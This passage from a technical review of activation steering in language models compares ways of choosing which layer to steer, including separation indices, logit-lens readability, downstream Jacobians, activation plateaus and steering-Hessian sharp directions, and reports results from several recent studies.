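| Last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% | 29.3 |
| Last token of the reply | 33% | 90% | 4.0 |

Layer selection carries over well when the vector comes from the whole reply, except for survival instinct. There, the three top-ranked layers in Llama reached a score of 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.76 at the best layer, and hardly any layer worked in Qwen. When the vector comes from the last token of the reply, the top-ranked layer was often useless. For hallucination in Gemma, steering there left the score at 0.24, the same as without steering.

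d′ is by far the highest at the last token of the prompt, but choosing the layer with the highest d′ is less reliable there than with the average over the reply. For hallucination in Llama, the layer with the highest d′ scored 0.44, while the best layer scored 0.97. This is probably because the two groups of prompts contain different instructions, which can separate their activations cleanly whether or not that difference drives the reply. Values of d′ can therefore be compared between layers for one kind of vector, but not between different kinds.

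d′ also does not reflect the risk of incoherent text, which a researcher would discover only by generating text. With vectors from the last token of the reply, no steering strength produced sufficiently fluent replies about immediate rewards at eight of Llama's layers.

The method does have a practical advantage over Billa's logit-lens predictor, because d′ needs only contrasting examples, while the predictor needs a single known target token.

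### Judging single replies

*Sweep Less, Steer More* also tests whether κ can show if steering worked on an individual input. After steering, the model processes the prompt and its steered answer again without the vector. If the answer's activation has a positive κ, the method predicts that the answer shows the behaviour. The study scores these predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

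In multiple choice, the coefficient was between 0.92 and 1.00 for immediate rewards, corrigibility and hallucination, excluding one case where it was undefined because every answer showed the behaviour. For survival instinct and sycophancy, it was between −0.07 and 0.30. The first three behaviours had a maximum d′ of 5 or more, and the other two had 2.5 or less. So the position of a single answer on the line is informative when the training examples separate well. Even then, κ only classifies existing answers and does not predict whether an input will respond to steering.

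In free text the method mostly failed. At the layer with the highest d′, the coefficients were generally near zero for all three kinds of vector. Most of the apparently high scores come from cases where every steered reply showed the behaviour. The coefficient is undefined there, so the study substitutes plain accuracy, which doesn't measure how well the method distinguishes successes from failures. Lower separation may explain the failure for vectors built from replies, but not for vectors built from prompts, whose training examples separated very cleanly. For vectors built from prompts, the training activations come from a point before the reply starts and the test activations come from the reply itself, so a line that separates the training activations may not separate the test activations.

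With only about 30 replies per test, coefficients between roughly -0.36 and 0.36 are compatible with chance. The tests could therefore have missed a weak relationship, but not one strong enough to replace a judge.

### Choosing several layers at once

Choosing layers becomes much harder when researchers steer at more than one, because 22 candidate layers can be combined in more than four million ways, too many to test. *LayerNavigator* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores each layer separately and steers at the promising ones. The score combines discriminability and consistency, which resemble d′ and directional agreement, and it uses the activations already collected to build the steering vectors. The paper reports better control than existing strategies for selecting layers.

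Scoring each layer separately doesn't measure how pushes at different layers interact. The residual stream carries a push at layer 12 forward to layer 18, so a second push at layer 18 acts on an activation that has already moved. Two layers that each work well alone may be redundant together, or pushing at both may make the text incoherent.

*Selective Steering* (2026) uses a different test of separation, which is whether the mean projections of the two groups have opposite signs. It finds this pattern emerging in the middle and later layers, and rotates activations only at layers that have it. The method builds on *Angular Steering*, which rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector, and which can make small models produce broken text. *Selective Steering* attributes such failures to steering every layer in the same way.

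A layer can fail this condition despite having a higher d′ than a layer that passes. Suppose the group means project to 8 and 2 on the chosen direction, with a spread of 1 in each group. Then d′ is 6, but *Selective Steering* would skip the layer because both means are positive. With means at 1 and −1 and the same spread, d′ is 2, but the layer qualifies. d′ measures positions from the midpoint between the groups, whereas the sign test measures them from zero. Since a rotation turns activations about zero, the sign test may suit rotation better than it suits adding a vector.

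### Readable is not the same as used

Separation at a given layer means that the activations there distinguish the two groups. Steering also requires the later layers to respond to the difference. In the formula for small pushes, g · v, that response is g. The index d′ depends on v and the spread of the examples, but not on g. If v = (3, 0) and an input has g = (0, 0.5), the slope is zero, however high d′ is.

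Contrasting examples can also stay separated past the layers where steering works best. Because the residual stream is a running sum, information written at layer 12 can remain readable at layer 28, after the model has used it. Qwen's results with vectors from the last token of the reply fit this explanation. For corrigibility, hallucination and sycophancy, d′ was highest at layers 24 to 30, while steering worked best at layers 14 to 18. Panickssery and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the drop around layer 17 of Llama 2.

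Two further results in Braun's thesis count against treating separation as the cause of good steering. In one, Braun trained classifiers to tell the groups apart and found directions along which the groups had little or no overlap, even in datasets where steering worked badly. This is weaker evidence than it seems that information can be readable but hard to steer with, because Braun fitted and examined the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations. With 4,096 numbers in each activation, some direction will almost always separate 1,000 points, whatever their labels.

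The other result, which is harder to dismiss, comes from comparing prompt types. Adding instructions or worked examples made the training differences agree more closely, but the resulting vectors did not steer better. If agreement produced good steering, raising it should have helped. However, every test question used the plain format with a prefilled answer slot, which may have favoured vectors trained on similar prompts.

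Braun suggests that separation and steerability could both result from the model having a single coherent direction for the behaviour, and Bhattarai and Alhanai caution that an unknown third factor might cause both. If so, d′ can still be a useful guide even though separation doesn't cause steerability, but it should misrank layers where the direction is clear and later layers no longer depend on it. For now, the safest use of d′ is to shortlist about three layers and then steer at each.

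## The view that the best layer is where the output layer can read the concept

The index d′ shows whether positive and negative examples separate at a layer, but not whether later layers will turn that difference into words. Billa proposes a logit-lens measure closer to the output and argues that steering works at the layers where the output layer can already read the right word. In Billa's tests on factual completions, these layers were mostly in the last quarter of the network.

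### The Linear Accessibility Profile

Billa's Linear Accessibility Profile consists of three numbers for each layer. The main one, A_lin, is the accuracy of the logit lens, which is the share of prompts for which the correct next token gets the highest logit when the output layer is applied at layer ℓ. Each prompt has a single correct next token, such as "France" after "Paris is the capital of". Chance accuracy is close to zero because Gemma-2-2B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. The measure needs no training, and Billa estimates that it takes about one-thirtieth of the compute of a layer sweep in a 32-layer model.

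The probe gap measures what the logit lens misses. At each layer, Billa trains a small nonlinear network, or probe, to correct the activation before the output layer reads it. If A_mlp is the accuracy with this correction, the gap is

Δ = A_mlp − A_lin

With A_mlp at 0.9 and A_lin at zero, the activation contains enough information to find the answer, but the output layer can't read it directly.

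The third number, λ, measures how sensitive the logits are to small random changes in the activation. Billa adds a random vector 1% as long as the activation, divides the size of the resulting change in the logits by the vector's length, and averages over ten random directions. Billa takes a high λ as a sign that steering at that layer will have unpredictable effects.

### The output-alignment argument

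Let C stand for the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix together, so that C(h) is the list of logits for an activation h. If C is roughly linear and the layers in between make little difference, adding a vector d gives

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

The effect of steering is then C(d), the steering vector passed through the output layer. The vector makes "Paris" more likely if C(d) gives it a high score, but makes unrelated tokens more likely if they get the high scores instead.

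*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) describes the simplest case, in which the steering direction d is the target token's row u of the unembedding matrix. Ignoring normalisation, adding u to the hidden state h always raises the token's logit, from u · h to u · (h + u) = u · h + ‖u‖². Part of a vector added at an earlier layer can also reach the output, because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it.

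Billa checked the argument by ranking every token by its score in C(d). In Gemma-2-2B, the target token ranked third for a vector that separates Europe from Asia, and steering raised its probability by 0.20. For a vector that separates even from odd numbers, the target ranked about 15,000th, and steering raised its probability by less than 0.01. In three models, the target's score in C(d) had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.84 with the steering effect across concepts.

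The approximation ignores the layers between the push and the output. In the formula for small pushes, g · v, it takes g from the unembedding matrix and uses it at every layer. This should be nearly right at the end of the network and less accurate in earlier layers. The Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaces the ignored layers with their average linear effect over a thousand prompts. It finds meaningful words in layers where the logit lens gives uninterpretable output. A concept that doesn't show up in the logit lens may therefore already be in a form that later layers tend to turn into words.

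### Three regimes in Gemma-2-2B

Billa measured the profile on five families of prompts in Gemma-2-2B, whose 26 layers are numbered 0 to 25. The last two columns give the first layer at which each accuracy passes a threshold.

| Family | Example | Best A_lin | Best A_mlp | A_mlp above 0.5 | A_lin above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, → Thursday | 0.71 (layer 24) | 0.95 | Layer 1 | Layer 19 |
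| Arithmetic | 2 + 5 = → 7 | 0.69 (layer 23) | 0.90 | Layer 11 | Layer 21 |
| Word transform | The opposite of hot is → cold | 0.51 (layer 24) | 0.65 | Layer 19 | Layer 18 |
| Analogy | hot is to cold as big is to → small | 0.45 (layer 24) | 0.63 | Layer 20 | Layer 17 |
| Geography | Paris is the capital of → France | 0.28 (layer 25) | 1.00 | Layer 7 | Layer 22 |

The logit lens gets no prompt right in any family up to layer 15. Its accuracy then rises sharply, mostly between layers 18 and 24. Billa found the same late rise in a Llama, a Mistral and a Qwen model.

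Billa divides these results into three regimes. If the nonlinear probe fails, the concept is absent from the activation and no steering method can work. If the probe succeeds but the logit lens fails, the concept is present but not aligned with the output, so a difference-in-means vector should fail, although a nonlinear method might succeed. If the logit lens succeeds, a difference-in-means vector should work. Geography shows the second regime most clearly, since the probe finds every answer while the logit lens finds at most 28% of them.

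Billa places all five families in the middle regime at layer 15 because the probe's accuracy there is above 0.7. But in the other figures, the probe's accuracy for word transforms and analogies never exceeds 0.65 at any layer and passes 0.5 only at layers 19 and 20. For these two families, the concept at layer 15 looks closer to absent than to present but misaligned.

A trained probe can also overstate what the activation contains. Billa's probe finds most of the sequence answers at layer 1, where the model has done very little computation, so the probe may have learned part of the order of days and months itself. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested for such shortcuts by training a second probe on shuffled answers, a control that Billa does not report. For a task about the colours of objects, the real probe ranked the right colour in its top ten guesses 82% to 88% of the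 time, but the probe trained on shuffled answers did as well or better. Both could succeed by learning which colours are common.

### Which concepts can be steered

To test steering, Billa picks one target answer in each family, such as "Spanish" in geography. The steering vector is the mean activation on prompts with that answer minus the mean activation on the other prompts. Billa adds this vector to the activations on the other prompts and measures how much the target's probability rises.

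Across the original families, the rank correlation between readability and steering effect was 0.18, indistinguishable from zero. Billa attributes this to differences in the number of possible answers, the prompt format and the number of target prompts. There were 74 target prompts for "9" in arithmetic, but only three for "dark" in analogies.

Billa therefore built 25 controlled families, each with two possible answers, about 22 items per answer and the same sentence templates for both. In the 24 families where steering could be measured, the highest A_lin at any layer predicted the largest steering effect, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91 in five Pythia, Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Readability in a small model also predicted which concepts would steer in a larger one, with a correlation of 0.85 between Qwen-1.5B and Llama-8B.

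Part of this agreement comes from concepts that score near zero on both measures, as Billa acknowledges. Among families with a peak A_lin above 0.1, the correlation falls to 0.50 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.52 in Gemma-2-2B, but stays between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. Low readability is a good reason to expect steering to fail, but some readable concepts also steer poorly. In Gemma, none of the measured families below 0.1 gained more than 0.024 in probability, while those above it gained from 0.006 to 0.198.

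Billa discusses two exceptions. The vector for even and odd numbers failed because it didn't point towards the word "odd", even though the logit lens could often read the answer. For "he" and "she", the vector did point towards the right word, but "she" already had a probability of about 0.4, which left less room for an increase. The size of this failure is uncertain, because Billa gives the gain as 0.012 in one place and 0.151 in another. Billa recommends checking the target's starting probability as well as A_lin.

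The controlled result may also not help someone who wants to compare a change of topic with a change of tone. Those concepts differ in format and number of possible answers, much as the original families did, and A_lin didn't predict which of the original families would steer best.

### Which layer to choose

Within a family, Billa correlates A_lin with the steering effect across layers and reports an overall range of 0.63 to 0.92. Both quantities rise with depth, so they would be somewhat correlated even if neither influenced the other. For the five Gemma families together, the correlation is 0.78 before controlling for depth and 0.51 afterwards, although these are different kinds of correlation. For geography alone, the correlation after controlling for depth is 0.37 and no longer statistically significant.

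The next table shows the gain in the target's probability at the best layer in a full sweep, at the layer with the highest A_lin, and at layer 24, the second-to-last layer. Here Billa excludes the final layer when choosing by A_lin.

| Family | Best layer | Highest A_lin | Always layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| Word transform | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 |
| Analogy | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
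| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 |

Choosing the layer by A_lin does almost as well as a full sweep, but so does always steering at layer 24. Layer 24 matches A_lin's choice in three families and loses 8% and 21% of the gain in the other two. For these prompts, most of the benefit comes from steering at a late layer, and using the A_lin profile to choose which one adds a smaller improvement.

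Leaving out the final layer matters for geography because the concept's A_lin is highest there, at layer 25, yet steering at that layer achieves only 0.1% of the best layer's effect. This is a problem for the output-alignment argument, which should hold best at the final layer because no later layers can interfere. Billa suggests that Gemma's final layer represents information differently.

Sensitivity to random pushes predicts the steering effect about as well as readability does. In Gemma, steering tends to be weaker at layers with higher sensitivity, and in three of the five families this correlation is stronger than the one for A_lin. For arithmetic, it is −0.99, compared with 0.72 for A_lin. A random push contains no information about the target word, so some of what makes a layer good for steering may have little to do with whether the concept is readable there. How later layers amplify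 or damp a push is a separate explanation for why some layers steer better than others.

### Why better readers choose worse layers

Billa also tried choosing layers with a trained linear classifier instead of the logit lens. The classifier exceeded 93% accuracy at every layer in all five families, including early layers where steering had no effect. In the sequence family, steering at the classifier's best layer raised the target's probability by only 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer overall. The classifier's layer also did poorly for geography (0.034 against 0.084) but reasonably well for arithmetic (0.113 against 0.130).

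Billa's explanation also applies to Braun's classifiers. Each activation contains so many numbers that some direction will separate the groups whether or not the output depends on it. The accuracy of Billa's classifier may also be unimpressive, because only ten of the 433 sequence prompts have the target answer. If Billa trained the classifier on those unbalanced groups, it could reach 98% by always predicting "not the target".

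The tuned lens, which adds a trained correction at each layer before applying the output layer, can fail in the same way. It raised the readability of geography at layer 22 from 0.26 to 0.70, and using it to select a layer gave the best one for that family. But for analogies, steering at the layer selected with the tuned lens gave only 8% of the best effect, and for arithmetic, steering at the selected layer slightly lowered the target's probability. Billa concludes that the uncorrected logit lens is better for choosing a layer because it measures alignment with the output layer the model actually uses.

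### Redirecting London to Paris

Billa also tested the method on generated text, using 20 prompts with the answer "Paris" and 20 with the answer "London". In Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens detects nothing up to layer 19, and its accuracy peaks at 0.20 at layer 22. Adding the Paris vector at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Adding it at layer 13, the middle of the network, left the completions unchanged. In OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, steering worked at layer 13 but not at layer 8, the middle layer.

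The demonstration shows that the middle layer can be a poor choice for this kind of task, but the published completions use a strength of 1.0 at both layers, and a higher strength at the middle layer might have worked. Activation vectors also get longer with depth in Gemma, so a difference vector from layer 13 may be much shorter than one from layer 22.

A second demonstration, on refusal in a small Llama model, supports the separation view more than Billa's. Billa measured how well harmful and harmless prompts separate along the refusal direction, not whether the output layer could read an answer. Across eight layers, this separation correlated with the steering effect at 0.945, and the separation was already nearly perfect at the middle layer.

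### Raising one word's score

Even successful steering near the output may only make one word more likely. In the Paris example, the first steered word is enough to set the topic of what follows, so a fluent continuation about France doesn't show that steering changed what the model represents as true about Big Ben.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors, one layer at a time, to improve a model's answers to maths problems. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector at the last layer closed more than half the gap between the base model and full training. It mainly made "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, with no steering, recovered about 75% of the vector's gain.

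The vector one layer earlier worked differently and improved accuracy further. It acted largely through the final layer's feed-forward step, and it favoured words about the process of solving a problem as well as "To". When Sinii and colleagues made it skip the final layer, its benefit fell to about that of the last-layer vector. The extra gain therefore came from the final layer's computation, which the output-alignment argument leaves out.

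*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) separates the two effects within a single vector. It steers a model from choosing one software tool to choosing another, and splits each steering vector into a part that points toward the first token of the new tool's name and a part orthogonal to it. At the last layer, the orthogonal part alone was much less effective than the whole vector.

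Making the right words more likely is still useful if the aim is to change the topic. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) studied sparse-autoencoder features in two Gemma-2 models and used the logit lens to find the words each feature promotes most. They then amplified each feature on a neutral prompt and scored it by how much more likely those words became. High-scoring features were concentrated in the last third of the network. Keeping only the highest-scoring features raised the average number of these words in each steered text from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4.

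Selection also helped among later-layer features alone, where the average started at about 0.8, so depth alone doesn't explain the effect. The word count favours features that promote their own words, but selection also raised the score on AxBench, a separate steering benchmark, from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 of the larger model. Arad and colleagues have to steer once to compute the selection score, so it doesn't measure readability alone.

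### Steering before the concept is readable

The best layer for other behaviours can come before any concept is readable with the logit lens. In Gemma-2-2B, Tan and colleagues found that layer 14 was best for many of their multiple-choice datasets, whereas none of Billa's five families becomes readable before layer 16. The tasks differ, so this doesn't refute Billa's results, but it shows that they aren't a general rule for the model.

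In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared the best layers for reading emotional tone with the best layers for steering it, in models that process text, sound and images. They set each push to 12% of the activation's length to make the layers easier to compare. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-Omni, the best single layer for steering was between 17 and 20, depending on the emotion. The word for the target emotion typically didn't enter the logit lens's top 50 until layer 23. At the last layer, 27, a push towards joy had no more effect than a random push.

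Wang and colleagues infer that steering works best after the model has formed a stable representation but before its next word is fixed. They predict the best layer by multiplying a term for how well a trained probe can detect the emotion by a term for how many layers remain. With constants fitted separately to each model, the formula finds the best layer in Qwen and misses by one layer in Phi-4. In MiniCPM, it predicts layer 10, but steering worked best at layer 19. The researchers suggest that another factor, specific to each model, sets the earliest layer at which steering works.

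The strongest evidence that the output layer need not be able to read a concept where steering works comes from Nadaf's experiments with function vectors, which are meant to make a model carry out a task. Nadaf computes these vectors by subtracting the average activation on prompts without worked examples from the average on prompts with them. The experiments cover 12 tasks, such as forming plurals and naming capitals, in six models. In ten of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the logit lens failed at every layer. The reverse happened in only three. For naming capitals in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, steering at layer 4 reached an accuracy of 0.88, although the logit lens ranked the right token in its top ten for at most 6% of prompts at any layer.

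These figures probably exaggerate the mismatch. For naming capitals, steering counts as successful if the answer appears anywhere in the first five generated tokens, while the logit lens counts as successful only if it finds one particular token at the next position. But even in the 58 of 72 combinations where both methods succeeded, their best layers could be far apart. For past tenses in the instruction-tuned Llama, the best steering layer averaged 13.8 across prompt formats, but the answer became readable only at layer 24.

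Better decoders remove only part of the mismatch. Nadaf's version of the tuned lens closed only one of 14 gaps, counted slightly differently, and a nonlinear probe closed five of the original ten. The function vectors themselves also produced mostly unrelated tokens when passed through the output layer, even when steering accuracy was above 0.90, so steering can't require a high score for the target in C(d).

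Billa's vector pushes every prompt towards the same word, so it helps if the output layer can read that word directly. A function vector for capitals has to produce "Paris" for France and "Tokyo" for Japan, so it can't work by raising the score of a single token. Later layers have to combine the vector's instruction with the country in the prompt, which may be why the function vector works best when added early.

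## The view that later layers decide what a push does

Function vectors rely on later layers to turn one instruction into different answers. A broader view is that every steering vector's effect depends on the layers after it, which can strengthen the push, weaken it or change its direction. On this view, the best layer to steer is the one whose push later layers turn into the intended output.

### From a push to a change in the logits

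Each later layer adds an update to the residual stream, and the update depends on the activation that the layer receives. If a small change δ enters layer k, the layer passes on δ plus the change in its own update. That second part is roughly Aₖδ, where the matrix Aₖ holds the rates at which the numbers in the update change with the numbers in the activation. The change therefore leaves the layer as (I + Aₖ)δ, where I is the identity matrix, which returns any vector unchanged. Repeating this for every layer from ℓ + 1 to the last layer, L, gives

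change in logits ≈ α · C (I + A_L) ⋯ (I + A_ℓ₊₁) v = αJv

C is again the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, treated as linear, and J is the downstream Jacobian. The formula covers a push at the token whose prediction is being measured. A push at earlier tokens also reaches that prediction through attention, which adds terms to the formula.

The layer damps the push if Aₖδ points against δ, amplifies it if Aₖδ points along δ, and otherwise changes its direction. The Jacobian differs between layers because a push at an earlier layer passes through more of these matrices. It differs between inputs because the rates in Aₖ depend on the activation, and between models because those rates also depend on the weights. Billa's output-alignment argument amounts to setting every Aₖ to zero, which leaves only C.

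Small effects in single layers can compound. A push that lengthens by 5% in each of 15 layers ends up about twice as long, and one that shortens by 5% in each ends up less than half as long.

For small pushes, this formula follows from calculus, so no experiment could refute it. The open question is whether the effect of later layers on a push varies enough to explain why steering works well for some layers and inputs and badly for others.

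### One vector with opposite effects

A two-dimensional example shows how the same vector can help on one input and backfire on another. Suppose one layer remains after the push, the activation is (x, y), and the layer adds the product xy to the first number. If the first number is then the score m for the target answer over the other answer,

m = x + xy = x(1 + y)

The Jacobian for this score is g = (1 + y, x). For the steering vector v = (1, 0), the slope g · v is 1 + y, so it depends on y, a component of the activation that v doesn't change.

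- At (1, 1) the slope is 2, and adding v raises the score from 2 to 4.
- At (1, −1) the slope is 0, and the score stays at 0.
- At (1, −3) the slope is −2, and adding v lowers the score from −2 to −4.

The last input is anti-steerable. All three activations have the same position along v, so no measure based on that position could distinguish them. In a real model, y might encode whether a question contains a negation.

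Larger pushes can also change the slope. With v = (1, 1), the score of the input at (1, −3) becomes (1 + α)(−2 + α) = −2 − α + α². The first-order formula keeps only the −α term, so it predicts a fall at every positive strength. The score falls at first, to −2.25 at a strength of 0.5, but returns to −2 at a strength of 1 and reaches 0 at a strength of 2. The α² term comes from curvature, the rate at which the slope changes.

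### Small pushes that later layers absorb

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured damping across almost the whole network. They rotated the last-token activation at layer 2 towards a chosen direction, kept its length fixed, and recorded how far the activation near the end of the network moved. Small rotations had almost no effect, and the response grew substantially only beyond a certain angle, a pattern known as an activation plateau. Earlier work had found that plateaus are more pronounced when more layers separate the push from the measurement.

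On a plateau, the Jacobian term αJv is close to zero, so the first-order formula predicts almost no effect, even for a vector that works well once it is strong enough to leave the plateau. In one example from Gemma-2-9B, rotating the activation by 30 degrees at layer 2 made the model continue a neutral sentence with a story about poverty. This rotation is the same as adding a perpendicular vector 58% as long as the activation, then rescaling the result to the original length. By comparison, Wang and colleagues used pushes of 12% in their emotion experiments.

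How far a push must go to change the output depends on its direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the change in next-token probabilities and found that the most responsive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive. They propose that the network corrects errors selectively. Models probably represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap slightly, and each active feature produces weak false signals for others. A network that computes with such features would need to suppress the false signals while still responding to the real ones.

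They tested this by comparing pushes along single directions with pushes along mixtures. In their model, the response depends on the sum of the push's components along the feature directions, each raised to the power p. With p = 2 and equal sensitivities, only the total length matters, so a mixture of two directions leaves the plateau as easily as either direction alone. With p above 2, the mixture needs a larger push. For an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the push must be larger by a factor of

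2^(1/2 − 1/p)

For 318 pairs of difference-in-means directions, covering concepts such as gender, wealth and languages, the median p was 2.30. It was 2.02 both for random directions and for differences between randomly paired activations. The result held in six models and for pushes at layers 5, 10 and 20. Gradually turning the concept directions towards random ones lowered p from about 2.4 to 2.

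The preference for concept directions is consistent but small. At p = 2.3, a mixture needs a push only about 5% larger. The preference for the true features may be stronger, since an imperfectly aligned direction would give a lower p. The researchers also note that plateaus might have another cause, such as a general tendency to pull unusual activations back towards ordinary ones. They mainly measure how far activations move, not whether the movement produces the intended behaviour.

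### A push that fades within a few layers

Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, followed a behavioural push through the network. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read short stories and, after each sentence, rate how happy, sad or frightening the story was from 0 to 10. They trained linear probes to predict these ratings from the activations and used the probes' weights as steering vectors.

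Steering at one layer had no effect on the ratings because the change did not last to the output. Probes at successive layers detected a happier story at the steered layer, but the difference disappeared within a few layers. When Bigelow and colleagues steered at every layer from 7 to 14, the effect lasted to the output. They attribute the fading to self-repair, in which later layers counteract a disturbance.

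Other factors could explain part of this result. Eight pushes can add up to a much larger push than one, so the number of layers may matter less than the total strength. A probe at a later layer would also miss a push whose direction had changed, although the unchanged ratings show that the one-layer push had little useful effect whether or not its direction had changed.

The fading also depended on the vector. Difference-in-means vectors worked at a single layer in the same model, so later layers do not erase every one-layer push. These vectors had less influence on unintended emotions but a smaller maximum effect on the intended one. A probe's weights only have to predict the ratings, so they may point in a direction that later layers hardly use, much like Billa's classifiers. When a push at a given layer fails, the cause may therefore lie more in the vector than in the layer.

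### Trained vectors at every layer

A fairer comparison of layers would give each its own best vector. Sinii and colleagues came close to this in their reinforcement-learning experiments by training a separate vector at every layer. The table gives the model's average percentage accuracy on six sets of maths problems when it samples its answers.

| Vector added at | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
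|---|---|---|
| No layer | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| First layer | 35.1 | 21.0 |
| Best single layer | 40.1 (layer 16) | 24.7 (layer 9) |
| Last layer | 29.4 | 14.7 |
| All layers | 42.9 | 25.8 |

In Qwen, a trained vector at any single layer from 0 to 22 achieved 73% to 90% of the gain from steering at all layers. Llama's results were also fairly even up to the second-to-last layer. Trained vectors can therefore work at a wide range of layers, so the narrower peaks found with difference-in-means vectors may partly reflect how researchers build those vectors.

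However, a vector can produce some of this gain just by making the model's choices less random, which may be possible at many layers. Without steering, always choosing the most probable token raises Qwen's accuracy from 14.3 to 24.8 and Llama's from 11.7 to 21.5. In Llama, this effect alone would account for most of the gain in the table.

Layers 23 and 24 of Qwen are an exception. Their vectors reached an accuracy of only 20.9 and 21.1, compared with 35.5 at layer 22 and 38.2 at layer 25. Sinii and colleagues traced the drop by training vectors at successive points between layers 24 and 25. Accuracy recovered once they added the vector after the normalisation at the start of layer 25, so the normalisation was limiting the push. This is the most direct evidence that a later computation can make a layer bad for steering.

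Pushes from layer 22 and earlier also pass through layer 25, yet they work, presumably because the layers in between turn them into something that survives the normalisation. When the model always chose the most probable token, the drop was smaller, with 31.4 and 33.4 at the two layers compared with 37.1 at layer 22 and 40.8 at layer 25.

### Pushes that change direction

Vectors trained at different layers performed similarly, so an early vector might turn into the later layer's vector as it passes through the network. Sinii and colleagues tested this by steering at one layer and comparing the resulting change in activations at each later layer with the vector trained there.

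The changes soon diverged from the later vectors. For the vector at layer 14 of Qwen, the cosine similarity fell from 0.53 at layer 15 to 0.23 at layer 17 and 0.10 at layer 21, where the two were almost at right angles. But at each layer, the changes for different tokens still pointed partly in the same direction, and their similarity to the average change never fell below about 0.3.

Vectors at right angles can produce the same behaviour, so low similarity between vectors doesn't by itself show that the layers work differently. Sinii and colleagues therefore trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be at right angles to the original ones. Neither performed as well as the original, and the researchers conclude that steering at different layers relies on different mechanisms.

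Yet later layers eventually made many different pushes more alike again. At the output of Qwen's final layer, the average changes caused by vectors at layers 0 to 26 had similarities of at least 0.75 with one another. The change caused by the last layer's own vector had a similarity of only about 0.21 with the others. Training partly explains the similarity among the other changes, since it rewarded every vector for the same improvement in the answers.

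Vectors trained for the same purpose at the same relative depth can also depend on different parts of the network in different models. When Sinii and colleagues steered just before the final layer of Qwen, they recovered the full gain by passing the vector through only one attention head and the steps after it. In Llama, no single head was enough.

### Directions that later layers amplify

A small part of a steering vector can dominate the vector's effect if later layers amplify that part strongly. Suppose v = (10, 2), and a score rises by 1 for each unit of the first number and falls by 10 for each unit of the second. The first number adds 10 to the score and the second subtracts 20, so the vector lowers the score by 10. But the second number accounts for only 4 of the vector's squared length of 104, or about 4%. Removing it leaves (10, 0), which points in almost the same direction but raises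 the score by 10.

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* looks for such parts by measuring curvature. For each task it chooses a target token, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. The loss is the negative logarithm of the steered model's probability of starting its reply with that token. Averaged over inputs, this gives a function of the steering vector, and the steering Hessian is the matrix of its second derivatives:

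H = ∇²ᵥ E[−log p(target)]

The eigenvectors of H are directions at right angles to one another, and the size of each eigenvalue measures the curvature along its eigenvector. The paper calls the directions with the highest curvature sharp and those with the lowest flat. Their link to later layers is the approximation

H ≈ α² E[Jᵀ S J]

where S depends only on the model's token probabilities. Along a direction u, the curvature is α² times the average variance of the logit changes Ju, with likely tokens counting for more. A direction is therefore sharp if later layers turn a small push along it into large relative changes among the likely tokens. The approximation leaves out a term for the curvature of the later layers themselves, which the paper expects to be smaller.

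The experiments cover Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with four tasks and three layers per model, for 36 combinations in total. The condition number, which is the largest curvature divided by the smallest, ranged from 50 to 3,727, so later layers clearly respond much more to some directions than to others. But the exact figures depend on the estimation method, which finds smaller curvatures the longer it runs. In one test, running more iterations raised the condition number from 766 to 1,488.

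The 15 sharpest directions held between 1% and 5% of the CAA vector's squared length. This is more than the roughly 0.4% expected for a random vector, but still a small share.

### Do sharp directions reverse the behaviour?

The paper reports that steering with the sharp part alone reversed the behaviour in all 36 conditions, on 53% to 100% of evaluations. These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. An evaluation counts as a reversal if an undesired token is more likely than the target token after steering, even if the model already favoured the undesired token and steering moved it towards the target.

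Random vectors also had reversal rates of 60% to 86% in most conditions, and the sharp part exceeded 86% in only 17 of the 36. The clearest results are for refusal in Qwen and Llama, where the rate was at least 97% at every layer tested.

The experiment also rescales the sharp part to full length. A component with 1% to 5% of the original vector's squared length is only 10% to 22% as long as that vector, so rescaling makes it roughly 4.5 to 10 times as strong as in ordinary steering. The approximation for H also gives no reason to expect a reversal in particular, because the variance is the same for u and −u. High curvature indicates a strong response, which could be in either direction.

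### Removing the sharp part

A better test is to subtract only the sharp part from the CAA vector. The cleaned vector has a cosine similarity of more than 0.97 with the original and is less than 3% shorter. If all directions mattered equally, the two vectors should produce nearly the same text.

The paper compared the plain and cleaned vectors in free text in 25 conditions, covering sentiment, sycophancy and refusal of harmful requests, and the cleaned vector scored better in every one. For sentiment at layer 13 of Mistral, cleaning raised the score from 0.67 to 0.97. The largest differences came from vectors meant to strengthen refusal. In Qwen, the plain vector instead lowered the refusal rate from 78% to 36–44%, depending on the layer, while the cleaned vector raised it to 88–98%. In one of these conditions, removing only the sharpest direction raised the rate from 44% to 90%.

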